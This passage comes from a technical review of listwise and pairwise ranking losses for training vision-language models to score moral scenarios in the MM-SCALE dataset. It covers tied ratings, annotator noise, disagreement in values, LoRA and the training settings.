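Lan, Zhu and colleagues, in *Position-Aware ListMLE*, show that ListMLE can penalise a mistake at the top of the list less than one further down, even though it starts from the best item. They compare two imaginary scoring functions on five items. The first swaps the best two and gets the rest right, and the second gets the best two right and reverses the last three. With the scores they chose, ListMLE gives the correct order a probability of 4.0% under the first function and 0.9% under the second, so the loss is lower for the first. NDCG, the kind of ranking measure that Park and colleagues use, favours the second function, with a score of about 0.99 compared with 0.87 for the first.

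This is because ListMLE adds up the losses from each step with equal weight. To correct this, Lan and colleagues multiply each step's loss by a weight that shrinks down the list.

That may not be an improvement for moral judgments. A person searching the web looks mostly at the first few results, so mistakes there matter more. Someone who wants a model to recognise unacceptable actions may care more about the bottom of the list, where the model could swap a serious wrong with a mere rudeness. One could also build the ranking from the bottom by repeatedly picking the *worst* remaining action. In the worked example, this gives the human order a probability of 0.278 instead of 0.307 and pushes C down harder (0.26 instead of 0.20). ListMLE starts from the best action because it follows the Plackett-Luce convention, and nothing in a set of moral ratings favours that direction.

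### Why neither loss fixes a place on the 1 to 5 scale

Adding 10 to every score in the worked example gives 11.0, 11.5 and 9.5 but changes neither loss. The pairwise loss stays at 1.30 because it uses only the gaps between scores. ListMLE stays at 1.18 because adding a constant *c* multiplies every exponential by exp(*c*), which cancels from the top and bottom of each fraction. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that, under Plackett-Luce, adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the probability of every ranking unchanged. In MM-SCALE the image takes the place of the prompt, so the amount added can differ between images.

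A model could therefore reach a very low loss while scoring the actions under one image 104, 102 and 99, and those under another −3, −6 and −8. Nobody could use these scores to tell whether the best action in the second set was any good, or to compare scenarios under different images.

This matters for the "Unsafe Rate" that Park and colleagues report in the first version of MM-SCALE. The rate is the share of scenarios rated 2.5 or below that the model scores above 2.5. Adding 10 to all the model's scores could raise it to 100%, and subtracting 10 could lower it to zero, without changing either ranking loss. Neither loss trains the model to put the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable at 2.5. The level of its scores depends on other things, such as their values before training.

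Unlike the two ranking losses, squared error ties scores to the rating scale. It adds up (μ − *s*)² over the scenarios, where μ is the mean human rating. If people had rated A, B and C at 5, 3 and 1, the squared error of the scores 1.0, 1.5 and −0.5 would be 20.5. Raising all three scores by 2.33 would cut it to 4.2 without changing either ranking loss. Park and colleagues describe squared error as an optional addition to ListMLE. They use the combination in a calibration test, but their main comparison of training methods names only ListMLE. The yes/no baseline, BCE, fixes a boundary because it trains the model to predict which side of the 2.5 cut-off each scenario falls on, although the model's raw output naturally divides at 0.

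### How rating distances get lost, and how LambdaLoss uses them

Suppose people rate three scenarios under one image 5, 3 and 1, and three under another 3.3, 3.0 and 2.7. The first set runs from very acceptable to very unacceptable, while people find all three actions in the second middling. Both sets have the same order, so ListMLE gets the same target from each, and so does the pairwise loss over all pairs. Liu and colleagues object that nearly all existing preference methods, including the listwise ones, ignore how far apart the ratings are.

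In MM-SCALE, Park and colleagues present graded ratings as richer than yes/no labels. They are, but ListMLE uses the ratings only to sort the scenarios. If two ratings are tied, something else has to decide their order before the formula can be applied. People who ranked the scenarios in the same order without grading them would have produced the same training signal.

The model doesn't learn equal spacing either. For a set already in the right order, the ListMLE loss keeps falling as the scores move apart. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a loss of 0.72, scores of 4, 2 and 0 give 0.27, and no finite gap brings it to zero. Conflicts between sets limit the gaps. If one of two similar actions ranks higher in three-quarters of the images where both appear, the best compromise is a gap of log 3, or about 1.1. The gaps can therefore carry some information about distance, because closely rated actions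 probably change places more often from image to image. But a gap then reflects how *consistently* people prefer one action, not how much better they think it is. For example, almost everyone might think that holding a door open is better than not bothering, but only slightly.

LambdaLoss is a way to bring the ratings back in. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The LambdaLoss Framework for Ranking Metric Optimization*, developed it for web search, and Liu and colleagues applied it to language models under the name LiPO-λ. It takes the pairwise logistic loss and gives every pair a weight:

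loss = the sum, over pairs in which *i* has the higher rating, of Δᵢⱼ × log(1 + exp(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)))

Δᵢⱼ = |*G*ᵢ − *G*ⱼ| × |1/*D*ᵢ − 1/*D*ⱼ|

The weight combines the gap in *gain* between the two items with the gap in their *rank discount*. The gain is *G*ᵢ = 2^*y*ᵢ − 1, where *y*ᵢ is the item's rating, and the discount uses *D*ᵢ, the base-2 logarithm of 1 plus the item's position in the model's current order. Together, the two gaps give how much swapping the items would change DCG, the ranking measure from which NDCG derives. A pair counts for more when the ratings are far apart and when the swap would affect the top of the list. LambdaLoss is listwise even though it compares items in pairs, because each weight depends on where the model currently places the two items among all the others.

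In the worked example, the model's current order is B, A, C. Liu and colleagues use ratings between 0 and 1, so ratings of 5, 3 and 1 become 1, 0.5 and 0. The weights are 0.22 for A and B, 0.13 for A and C, and 0.21 for B and C, and the total loss is 0.26. The misplaced pair, A and B, accounts for 80% of it. With ratings of 3.3, 3.0 and 2.7, the same model scores give a loss of 0.04, and the upward push on A shrinks from 0.16 to 0.02. The model learns much less when people rate the items almost equally, which seems right.

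LambdaLoss uses the distances between ratings only to penalise mistakes about widely separated actions more heavily. It doesn't make the scores resemble ratings, because it still depends on the scores only through the gaps between them. Adding the same constant to every score therefore changes nothing, and widening the gap between correctly ordered actions always lowers the loss.

Applying the gain formula to moral ratings also requires some thought. On the original 1 to 5 scale, the gap in gain between a 5 and a 4 is 16, while the gap between a 2 and a 1 is 2. Before the discount for position, training would therefore treat confusing two acceptable actions as eight times as important as confusing two unacceptable ones. That is a strange priority for moral judgment, though it may suit search results, where the best page matters most. Rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 removes most of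 the imbalance.

Wang and colleagues also derive a simpler loss that might suit MM-SCALE better. It weights each pair only by the difference between its two ratings, not by position. A pair rated 5 and 3 would get a weight of 2, a pair rated 3.3 and 3.0 a weight of 0.3, and a tied pair a weight of 0. The first version of MM-SCALE tests neither of these losses.

### When the odds depend on what else is in the set

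Plackett-Luce assumes that the odds between two items stay the same whatever else is in the set. The odds of picking A over B are exp(*s*(A) − *s*(B)) at any step where both are available, and no other item's score appears in the formula. Statisticians call this assumption the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and the review of the Bradley-Terry model traces it to an axiom about choice that Luce proposed in 1959.

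*Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026), a paper on ranking computer algorithms, notes that this assumption lets a researcher drop an item without changing what the remaining scores mean. For MM-SCALE, scores learned from sets of three would then be compatible with scores learned from sets of five. The paper also describes the model as adding random noise from a particular distribution (Gumbel noise) to each item's score, independently for each item, and ordering the items by the totals.

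Moral comparisons could break this independence in several ways, the simplest being near-duplicates. Suppose two people in three rank "returning what was stolen" above "feeling guilty", and someone adds "giving back the stolen goods" to the set. Plackett-Luce gives the new scenario about the same score as the old one, so the probability that guilt comes first falls from 1/3 to about 1/5. But people who ranked guilt above returning the goods have no reason to change their minds because the same act is described twice, so guilt should still come first for one person in three. Workers wrote some of MM-SCALE's scenarios for images that already had several, so near-duplicates are likely.

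Another way involves people with different values. If half of a group puts honesty first and half puts kindness first, telling a painful truth and telling a white lie may each come first for half the group, so the odds between them are even. Suppose there is also a third action, tactfully saying nothing, which the second half prefers to lying. The truth still comes first for half the group, but the lie now comes first for nobody. The odds have gone from even to overwhelmingly in favour of the truth, although no one has changed their view of either the truth or the lie.

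One response is to fit several Plackett-Luce models, one for each group of like-minded people. In *MoPLEx*, Li and Wang (2026) do this for people's rankings of AI outputs. They report that it improved ranking accuracy on two preference datasets by an average of 15.2% over a single Plackett-Luce model and a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. This suggests that the problem occurs in ordinary preference data. The method requires each person's own rankings, but MM-SCALE's training target is an order based on mean ratings, which already merge the groups.

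Adding an option sometimes changes the moral character of another. Suppose a rescuer can either save one child and be seriously injured, or do nothing. Most people would rank the rescue first. Now add a third option, in which the rescuer suffers the same injury but saves a second child as well. Saving both comes first, but saving only one now looks perverse. Some people would rank it below doing nothing, which at least avoids the injury, so the third option reverses their order of the first two.

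Such reversals may be rare in MM-SCALE, because its scenarios are often not options that one person could choose between. A milder version could be common, because workers saw all the scenarios for an image together, and a rude remark may seem more acceptable beside an assault than beside an apology. Showing the remark alone to some raters and beside the assault to others would measure this effect.

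Some actions may also not belong on a single scale. Blume and colleagues give the example of two captions for a picture of an empty table, "a bowl of fruit on a table" and "a pitcher of water on a table". Both are wrong, and neither is clearly worse. They warn that forcing an order on such items adds noise to training, so they generate each caption by adding one more error to the previous one, which gives every chain a definite order. Nobody can construct moral scenarios that way. Breaking a promise and being stingy may be wrong in such different respects that ranking them means little, yet their mean ratings will still put one above the other unless they tie.

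Some ranking models don't rely on this assumption. Haldar and colleagues mention preference methods based on the Mallows model, in which an order becomes less likely the further it is from one central order. But changing the loss would not by itself let MM-SCALE's models handle the rescue case, because they score each scenario from the image and that scenario's text alone. Under either the pairwise loss or ListMLE, a model gives "saving one child" the same score whether or not saving both is possible. To capture the difference, it would need the whole set as input before scoring any scenario.

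## What a human ordering loses: ties, noise and disagreement

ListMLE needs a strict order without ties, which human ratings often don't supply. Two scenarios can have the same mean, or means so close that three other raters might have reversed them. Sometimes a mean averages two groups of people who hold opposite views. Sorting the scenarios discards this information, and the loss then treats every place in the order as equally certain.

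Ranking scenarios within one image does have an advantage over using the ratings themselves, because it avoids some of the problems with comparing ratings across people and images. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime*, a paper on how psychologists measure moral judgment, argues that ratings on a labelled scale have only relative meaning, just as a dog can be big for a house pet without being big for a mammal. One person's 4 under one image therefore can't safely be compared with another person's 4 under a different image.

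### How often scenarios tie

The mean ratings in the second version of MM-SCALE cluster near the top of the scale. Of the 21,977 scenarios, 8,355 have a mean that rounds to 4 and 4,314 have one that rounds to 5, together 58% of the total. Two scenarios picked at random from the whole dataset have the same rounded rating 25% of the time.

Exact ties are rarer than ties between rounded ratings, because each rounded rating covers two or three of the 13 possible means. Assuming three ratings per scenario, the published distribution implies that at least 9% of random pairs tie exactly and at least a quarter of random sets of three contain a tie. The shares would be this low only if the means were spread as evenly as possible within each rounded rating. However, the scenarios under one image are not a random sample. Park and colleagues wanted images that could support actions from across the scale,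 which should make ties rarer, but the shared setting may make them more common. The first version's training data also had a different mix of scenarios.

A sorting program puts tied scenarios in some order, often the order in which they were stored. Take the scores from the earlier worked example (A at 1.0, B at 1.5 and C at −0.5), but suppose people rated A and B equally and C lower. The model already scores C lowest, which is the only ordering the ratings support. If the program lists A first, ListMLE trains the model to score B below A, as in that example. If it lists B first, training moves B further above A. Either way, the model learns a preference between A and B that the ratings don't contain.

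A simple fix is to shuffle tied scenarios each time the program uses the set. The pushes to score A above B and B above A then largely cancel over time, and the loss is lowest when A and B have equal scores.

### How often noise reverses a pair

A mean of three ratings is also imprecise. In the second version, different annotators' ratings of the same scenario have an average standard deviation of 0.68. The error rates below are rough estimates based on that number, not results from the paper.

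The standard error of a mean of three ratings is 0.68/√3, or 0.39. The standard error of the difference between two such means is √2 times as large, or 0.56. We assume the errors are independent and normally distributed. The true gap is the gap that a very large number of similar raters would produce.

| True gap between two scenarios | Chance that three raters put them in the wrong order |
|---|---|
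| One third of a point | 27% |
| Two thirds of a point | 11% |
| One point | 4% |
| Two points | Under 0.1% |

Longer lists are more likely to contain an ordering error. If three scenarios are each a third of a point apart, all three come out in the right order only 48% of the time.

The figures in the table could be too low or too high. The paper doesn't give its formula for the standard deviation. If it divides by the number of ratings rather than one less than that number, the first figure rises to 31% and the third to 7%. But some of the variation comes from some raters being more generous than others, which doesn't affect the order when the same three people rate a whole set.

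Park and colleagues test ordering only on pairs at least one point apart because smaller gaps can fall within ordinary annotator variation. ListMLE has no such threshold.

This kind of noise mostly weakens what the model learns. If 27% of similar pairs across many images are in the wrong order, the best-fitting gap between their scores is only about 1.0, but the item that should rank higher still gets the higher score. However, a large model can memorise individual sets, including their errors.

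Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with a Plackett-Luce loss on rankings of four answers, some of which they deliberately corrupted. They measured Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) on clean test rankings. Swapping the two neighbouring answers with the closest ratings in every training ranking lowered tau only from 0.36 to 0.32. Moving a lower-ranked answer to the top of every ranking lowered it to 0.10. If moral ratings behave similarly, swapping scenarios with close ratings does fairly little harm, and the serious danger is ranking a scenario far from its proper place.

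### Losses that leave tied scenarios alone

One remedy is to go through the distinct ratings instead of the individual items. Zhu and Klabjan (2020), in *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings*, start with all the items that share the highest rating. Each of them competes separately against the items with strictly lower ratings, and never against the others in its group. The program then removes the whole group and repeats the process with the next rating down. Leaving out their weights, this gives:

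loss = the sum, over every *i* that outranks something, of log[exp(*s*ᵢ) + the sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all *j* with a lower rating] − *s*ᵢ

With ratings of 3, 3, 2 and 1 for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the loss compares *a* and *b* separately with *c* and *d*, then *c* with *d*. The terms are the same as in ListMLE if nothing ties, and the loss is zero if everything does. Zhu and Klabjan also multiply each term by 2^*r* − 1, where *r* is the item's rating. This weighting has the same drawback for moral ratings as the gain formula in LambdaLoss.

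*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces GraphDPO, which arrives at the same terms by representing preferences as a graph with an arrow from each answer to every worse one. Tied answers have no arrow between them, so the tie adds nothing to the loss. The scores are DPO's log-ratios, and the loss is an average over all answers that beat at least one other.

The GraphDPO experiments used mathematics and programming problems, with eight attempts at each. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, each attempt is either right or wrong, so the eight attempts form at most two tied groups and a strict order of all eight is mostly arbitrary. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with GraphDPO solved 92.4% of the test problems, compared with 88.8% for PRO, a method that fits a Plackett-Luce model to the strict order. On the harder MATH-500, the figures were 87.4% and 82.3%. These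 results don't use GraphDPO's option of adding a known correct solution to each graph. MM-SCALE's sets are shorter and contain fewer ties, so the benefit would probably be smaller. The GraphDPO experiments didn't include noisy human preferences.

A graph could also leave out doubtful comparisons. Suppose three scenarios have means of 4.33, 3.67 and 3.00. Under a one-point rule, only the first and last are far enough apart to compare. A graph can represent this with a single arrow from the first scenario to the last. Tied groups can't, because the middle scenario would have to tie with both of the others without those two tying with each other. The GraphDPO loss is defined for such graphs, and the paper suggests giving uncertain comparisons a weight between 0 and 1, but its experiments cover only tied groups.

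Statisticians have a different approach, which keeps the tie and gives it a probability. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling rankings in R*, distinguish two ways of understanding a tie. In the first, one strict order is correct but the measurement is too coarse to reveal it. The probability of the tied ranking is then the sum of the probabilities of all the strict orders that could lie behind it. In the second, a tie is a real outcome, like a draw in football. The Davidson-Luce model extends Plackett-Luce in this way. For two items it gives:

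*P*(A ties with B) = δ exp((*s*(A) + *s*(B))/2) / [exp(*s*(A)) + exp(*s*(B)) + δ exp((*s*(A) + *s*(B))/2)]

The parameter δ controls how common ties are, and setting it to 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model. When δ = 1, two items with equal scores tie a third of the time, and two items whose scores differ by 2 tie 24% of the time. Because ties are more likely when scores are closer, a tie in the data pulls the two scores together.

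The first interpretation probably fits MM-SCALE better. A scenario rated 4, 4 and 4 ties with one rated 5, 4 and 3, but a hundred more raters would almost certainly separate them.

The next table shows several of these methods applied to the example in which A and B tie and C ranks below them. A negative gradient means training raises the score.

| Treatment of the tie | Loss | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Gradient for C |
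|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListMLE with A placed first | 1.18 | −0.65 | +0.45 | +0.20 |
| ListMLE with B placed first | 0.76 | +0.17 | −0.43 | +0.26 |
| Random shuffling, on average | 0.97 | −0.24 | +0.01 | +0.23 |
| Sum over both strict orders | 0.25 | −0.16 | −0.08 | +0.24 |
| Distinct ratings, without weights | 0.33 | −0.18 | −0.12 | +0.30 |

The last two methods raise both tied scenarios and lower only C. Shuffling also brings A and B closer together, which makes sense if a tie is evidence that people find two actions about equally acceptable.

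### Losses that allow for a wrong order

These treatments handle exact ties but still treat a gap of a third of a point as a real difference. ListPL, which Jagerman, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2017) introduced in *Modeling Label Ambiguity for Neural List-Wise Learning to Rank*, handles both exact ties and small gaps. At each update, it samples an order from a Plackett-Luce model whose scores come from the human ratings, then applies ListMLE to that order. Each of two tied items ranks above the other half the time, items with close ratings often swap places, and items with ratings far apart seldom do.

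ListPL requires a choice of how to convert ratings into scores. If the score is three times the rating, two scenarios a third of a point apart swap in 27% of draws, and two a full point apart swap in 5%. These rates are very close to the noise estimated above. ListPL also preserves the distances between ratings, which ListMLE discards. Over many draws, the loss is lowest when the gaps between the model's scores match the gaps between the converted ratings, so a set rated 5, 3 and 1 has a different target from one rated 3.3, 3.0 and 2.7.

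Jagerman and colleagues tested ListPL on 10,000 web search queries with documents graded from 0 to 4. ListMLE began to do worse on unseen queries after about 100 passes through the training data, which they attribute to learning noise from arbitrary orders. ListPL did significantly better on the test queries. Search data suits the method especially well because a query can have far more documents than there are grades, so many documents tie.

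Wu and colleagues take a more pessimistic approach. Their loss mixes the human order with the order that would be worst for the model:

loss = (1 − ρ) × ListMLE of the human order + ρ × ListMLE of the worst order

The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to distrust the human order. Wu and colleagues prove that the worst order is always the reverse of the model's own ranking, so the program doesn't have to search every possible order. In the original worked example, where people ranked A, B, C, the worst order is C, A, B. Its ListMLE loss is 3.53, so with ρ at 0.05 the total loss rises from 1.18 to 1.30.

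The extra term discourages overconfidence. With two items and ρ at 0.05, the loss stops falling once the preferred item's score leads by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, whereas under plain ListMLE it keeps falling as the lead grows. But the method treats every order as equally unreliable, regardless of how close the ratings were.

The robust loss helps only modestly with the kind of noise MM-SCALE is most likely to have. With every near-tie swapped, it raised Qwen3-8B's tau only from 0.322 to 0.327. With every top place corrupted, it raised tau from 0.10 to 0.15. On clean rankings it lowered tau from 0.36 to 0.35. With ρ doubled to 0.1, it did worse than the ordinary loss in all three cases.

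Another option is to record how strong each preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks *comparisons* by strength, using signals such as how quickly a person answered or how far annotators agreed. A Plackett-Luce loss then trains the model to give larger score gaps to stronger preferences. Because some people are slower than others, the method compares signals only within groups of comparable answers, such as those from one annotator. It can also split a ranking into smaller ones without ties. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to reach the same accuracy. For moral ratings, agreement between annotators would be the obvious signal to try.

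As far as the first version of the paper states, MM-SCALE's training used none of these remedies.

### Disagreement that more raters would not remove

Asking 30 people instead of three would cut the standard error of a mean from 0.39 to 0.12, and most close pairs would then have a stable order. But more raters don't help when people hold opposite views.

Suppose a picture shows a shop, and the two scenarios are reporting a friend who steals and keeping quiet about it. Half of the population rates reporting 5 and keeping quiet 2, and the other half does the reverse. With enough raters, both means are 3.5, so the two actions tie even though nobody considers them equal. With three raters, one side always has a majority. If the split is two to one, the means are 4.00 and 3.00, and which action wins depends on who happened to take the task. That gap meets the second version's one-point threshold,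 so the pair would count as a clear human preference.

Splits like this may help explain why, on pairs at least one point apart, a single annotator matched the order given by the other two only 72% of the time, when the noise calculation predicts at least 80%.

In the abstract of the first version, Park and colleagues criticise yes/no and pairwise labels for missing the "continuous and pluralistic nature" of human moral reasoning. Scalar ratings capture the continuity, but averaging them into one order removes the pluralism. Dropping scenarios with widely varying ratings, as the first version did, also removes it.

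### Several orderings in the Moral Machine data

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) look for several orderings within one set of choices. Most of their data comes from seven language models, but they also analyse human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should spare. Their version has 50 characters, and each question is which of two should be sacrificed.

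They fit a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. Each choice first picks one ordering, number *k*, with probability π*ₖ*, and then follows that ordering's scores, except that with probability α*ₖ* it is a coin toss:

*P*(*i* over *j*) = the sum, over *k*, of π*ₖ* × [α*ₖ*/2 + (1 − α*ₖ*) σ(*sₖ*(*i*) − *sₖ*(*j*))]

The model allows up to five orderings but is biased towards using few. Chawla and colleagues summarise the result with an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out.

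For the human data this number is 2.57. The largest ordering, with 59% of the weight, spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. The second, with 26%, spares doctors, executives and other law-abiding people of high status at the expense of children and pregnant women. A third ordering has the remaining 15%. A single average ranking would hide the second ordering almost completely.

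The percentages are shares of comparisons, not of people. The model picks an ordering separately for each choice, so a figure of 26% could mean that 26% of people always protect status or that everyone does so 26% of the time. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no independent check on the orderings and that correlated errors could look like several orderings.

Their tests on facts give a further reason for caution. When they asked seven language models which of two American cities was larger, four also appeared to have several orderings. One of these, DeepSeek-R1 14B, placed Denver third in two orderings and 41st in its main one. City size is a factual question, so these differences don't reflect a clash of values. Finding a mixture therefore doesn't prove that people hold different moral views, although the human orderings here are easy to recognise as such.

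Suppose, though, that 26% of people really did hold the second view. Three randomly chosen raters would include none of them 41% of the time, and two or three of them 17% of the time. A dataset like MM-SCALE would then record the majority view's order in most sets and the minority view's in about one in six, and the order alone would not show which view it reflected.

### One order or several

In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defend a single consensus without claiming that it is correct. They argue that social dilemmas rarely have an objectively right answer and that people facing one often want "reference, not truth". A shared reference also makes it possible to notice when a judge has misunderstood something.

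The consensus scores come from a statistical method rather than a simple mean. The method assumes that each dilemma is either acceptable or unacceptable, estimates how well each annotator's scores separate the two kinds, and gives more influence to annotators who separate them more reliably. The annotators in the experiments are language models, so this weighting is less delicate than it would be with people. With human annotators, it would treat a person who consistently holds a minority moral view as unreliable, reducing the influence of people who are already outvoted under a simple mean.

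Averaging can also find a compromise. The shop example could include a third action, persuading the friend to take the goods back. Suppose half the population rates reporting, persuading and keeping quiet 5, 4 and 1, while the other half rates them 1, 4 and 5. Persuading then comes first with a mean of 4.00, and the other two tie at 3.00. Everybody finds persuading acceptable, although nobody's own ratings give that order. If each group had its own model, each model would rank first an action that the other half of the population strongly rejects.

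The case for several orderings is strongest when the model's users are divided. From a single score, a user in the minority would conclude that people disagree with them, when in fact many agree. A single score also hides whether people agree on a middling rating or are split, and a developer might want the model to speak cautiously only when people are split. Models can easily learn only one side's ordering. Chawla and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering on the Moral Machine questions, which resembled the human majority's.

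Fitting several orderings takes more data than fitting one. The Moral Machine analysis has only 50 characters, and each appears in many comparisons. But most scenarios in MM-SCALE belong to a single image and have three ratings, far too few to fit separate scores for different groups. To find such groups, a researcher would have to track individual annotators across images and look for those who tend to rank alike.

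A simpler compromise would keep one model but train it only on pairs that all three annotators put in the same order. In the shop example with a two-to-one split, the loss would not compare the scores for reporting and keeping quiet. The model would learn the orderings that annotators agree on, and its ranking of contested pairs would come from elsewhere, perhaps from its pretraining. Nobody appears to have tried this on MM-SCALE.

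### Whose disagreements the data can contain

No method can recover a view that the raters didn't express. MM-SCALE's annotators were English-speaking workers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Park and colleagues say the pool still varies in age, gender, education, politics and region, and they collected optional demographic information so others could compare subgroups. They also warn that moral judgments and views on which evidence matters may differ across cultures and languages.

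A mixture fitted to these ratings could reveal a divide between, say, older and younger Americans, but not an ordering that is common in Indonesia or Nigeria and rare among these workers. Moving an elderly parent into a care home, for example, might get a 4 from all three raters and a much lower rating elsewhere. The raters would agree perfectly, and every loss described above would treat that 4 as reliable. Park and colleagues suggest using their annotation interface, MORALE, to collect ratings from other communities, which would at least make such differences visible.

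## How a vision-language model is trained to score scenarios

Park and colleagues trained models on ranked sets for only the first version of MM-SCALE, so all the training settings below come from that version. They added a score head to each of four existing VLMs, then trained the head and a small number of extra weights to rank scenarios in the same order as people did. The VLM never generates an answer during this training, so the result is a scoring model, like the reward model in RLHF.

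### One training step

The set about physical discomfort can serve as an example. People rated being grateful 5, drinking something to cool off 4 and getting someone water 3. A training step runs as follows:

1. The program loads one image, its scenarios (between one and five) and their human order.
2. It pairs the image with each scenario and runs the VLM once per pair, so this set takes three runs. Each run produces a long list of numbers, the model's internal state, which depends on both the picture and the words.
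3. The score head turns each internal state into one score.
4. ListMLE compares the three scores with the human order and gives a single loss.
5. The program works backwards from the loss to find how each trainable weight affected it, then changes every one of those weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

If a new head scores all three scenarios 0, every order is equally likely and the loss is 1.79. Training then pushes the scores for gratitude and the cool drink up, with strengths of 0.67 and 0.17, and the score for fetching water down, with a strength of 0.83.

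These pushes always cancel out under ListMLE, which limits what the head can learn. Many heads add a constant to every score as their last step. ListMLE gives that constant no net push, so it stays close to its initial value.

With a linear head, anything the image adds equally to all three internal states also cancels, so the image affects the head's training only where it changes the scenarios' states differently. If the wording alone predicts the order, the model can reach a low loss without using the image. Training a second copy on blank images would show how much the image contributes.

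Reward models usually score each candidate in a separate run, according to *You Only Judge Once* (2026), which introduces a multimodal reward model that scores all the candidates in a single run. Such a model might be able to take the other scenarios into account when scoring each one, as the earlier example of the rescuer and the two children requires. But its scores might also depend on the order of the scenarios in the input.

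### Where a head reads the model

A VLM processes its input in dozens of layers, and the head that produces the score can be attached after any of them. Rafailov and colleagues describe the common choice for language models as adding a linear layer on top of the final transformer layer.

The final layer may not be the best place to attach the scoring head. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, froze several sizes of Qwen3-VL and trained only a linear head. They changed one fact in many captions taken from the web, such as "a red fence" to "a blue fence", and trained the head to score the original higher. In the models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, the best layer was 12 below the top. In the 4-billion-parameter model, moving the head down from the last layer raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points on the benchmark they used to choose the layer. The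 last layers of a language model prepare its prediction of the next word, which may explain why a judgment about the whole input is easier to read from an earlier layer.

The choice probably matters less when training can also change the layers below the head, as in MM-SCALE. Training only the head on a frozen VLM would still be a useful comparison. If the head could recover most of the human order this way, the VLM must already have encoded that information, and the ratings would mainly have trained the head to extract it.

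### Changing a large model with few weights

Training every weight of a VLM with billions of parameters takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoid this by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to some of them. Write *W* for one of the model's weight matrices. The adapted model uses:

*W* + (α/*r*) *BA*

*B* is a tall, narrow matrix and *A* is a short, wide one. The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, and α scales the correction. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 4, *B* and *A* together have 32,768, or about 0.2% as many. Because *B* starts at zero, so does the correction, and the VLM begins training with its original behaviour.

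The low rank restricts how the matrix can change, but Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough even for a model as large as GPT-3. When they adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3's attention layers at rank 4, they needed to store only 35 megabytes for each new task instead of 350 gigabytes. The correction can be added to *W* after training, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original, and subtracting it restores the original model.

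Park and colleagues use rank 4 with α at 16, which multiplies *BA* by 4.

Training only a few weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. On the unsafe questions mentioned earlier, the LoRA version of LLaVA-v1.5 failed to refuse 31%, compared with 26.5% for the fully fine-tuned version. The gap closed when Zong and colleagues retrained both versions without the harmful examples they had found. They suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a small amount of data, including harmful examples. Misordered moral rankings could have a similar effect, although nobody has tested this on MM-SCALE.

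### The training settings

| Setting | First version of MM-SCALE |
|---|---|
| VLMs | LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 Vision, InstructBLIP |
| LoRA | Rank 4, α = 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 |
| Passes through the training data | 5 |
| Batch | One ranked set |
| Image size | At most 336 × 336 pixels |
| Data split | 9 to 1 |

All four VLMs date from 2023 or 2024, so they were old by the time the paper appeared. The limit on image size kept the graphics processors from running out of memory, since one set can require up to five runs of the VLM. But shrinking an image may remove details that influenced the annotators, such as a facial expression in the background.

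Each batch holds one ranked set, so each update depends on the ratings for a single image. If Park and colleagues split the data by image and updated the weights after every set, nine-tenths of the 9,260 images would give about 8,300 training sets, and five passes would give roughly 42,000 updates. A badly ordered set moves the weights in the wrong direction, and only later sets can correct the error.

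The MM-SCALE dataset is small for training this kind of model. Its first version has 32,212 scenarios in sets of one to five, which can contain at most about 57,000 pairs, including ties. *BaseReward* (2025) describes a reward model with a similar design, a two-layer head added to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on 2.8 million preference pairs.

BaseReward also tried four learning rates before choosing one. Tuning the rate matters when comparing losses because each loss produces gradients of a different size. If MM-SCALE used the same rate for all three of its training methods, part of any difference in their results could come from how well that rate suited each one.

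Park and colleagues don't say whether they split the data by image or by scenario. If they split by scenario, the model could train on some actions under an image and be tested on the others. Few images would also have enough test scenarios to rank, because an image with four scenarios would have only a 5% chance of having two or more in the test set. They therefore probably split by image, unless their test rankings mixed scenarios from different images. Even a split by image can leak information if several images illustrate the same NormBank situation, since nearly identical scenarios could appear in both the training and test sets.

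### The two baselines, BPO and BCE

The first version compares ListMLE with two other losses on the same ratings. BPO, the pairwise baseline, takes two scenarios under one image and trains the model to score the higher-rated one above the other. BCE, the yes/no baseline, takes one scenario at a time. It labels the scenario acceptable if its mean rating is above 2.5 and unacceptable otherwise, then applies binary cross-entropy:

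loss = −log σ(*s*) for an acceptable scenario, and −log(1 − σ(*s*)) for an unacceptable one

Here σ(*s*) is the probability the model gives to the scenario being acceptable.

The next table gives the initial gradient of each loss with respect to the scores when all three scenarios in the discomfort set have a score of 0. A negative gradient means that training raises the score. The last row is for the optional squared-error term.

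| Loss | Gratitude (rated 5) | Cool drink (rated 4) | Fetching water (rated 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListMLE | −0.67 | −0.17 | +0.83 |
| BPO, all three pairs | −1.00 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| BPO, highest and lowest only | −0.50 | 0.00 | +0.50 |
| BCE | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Squared error | −10 | −8 | −6 |

BCE raises all three scores equally, so the model learns nothing from this set about which action people prefer. With BCE, the model can learn an order within a set only when some ratings are above 2.5 and others are below it.

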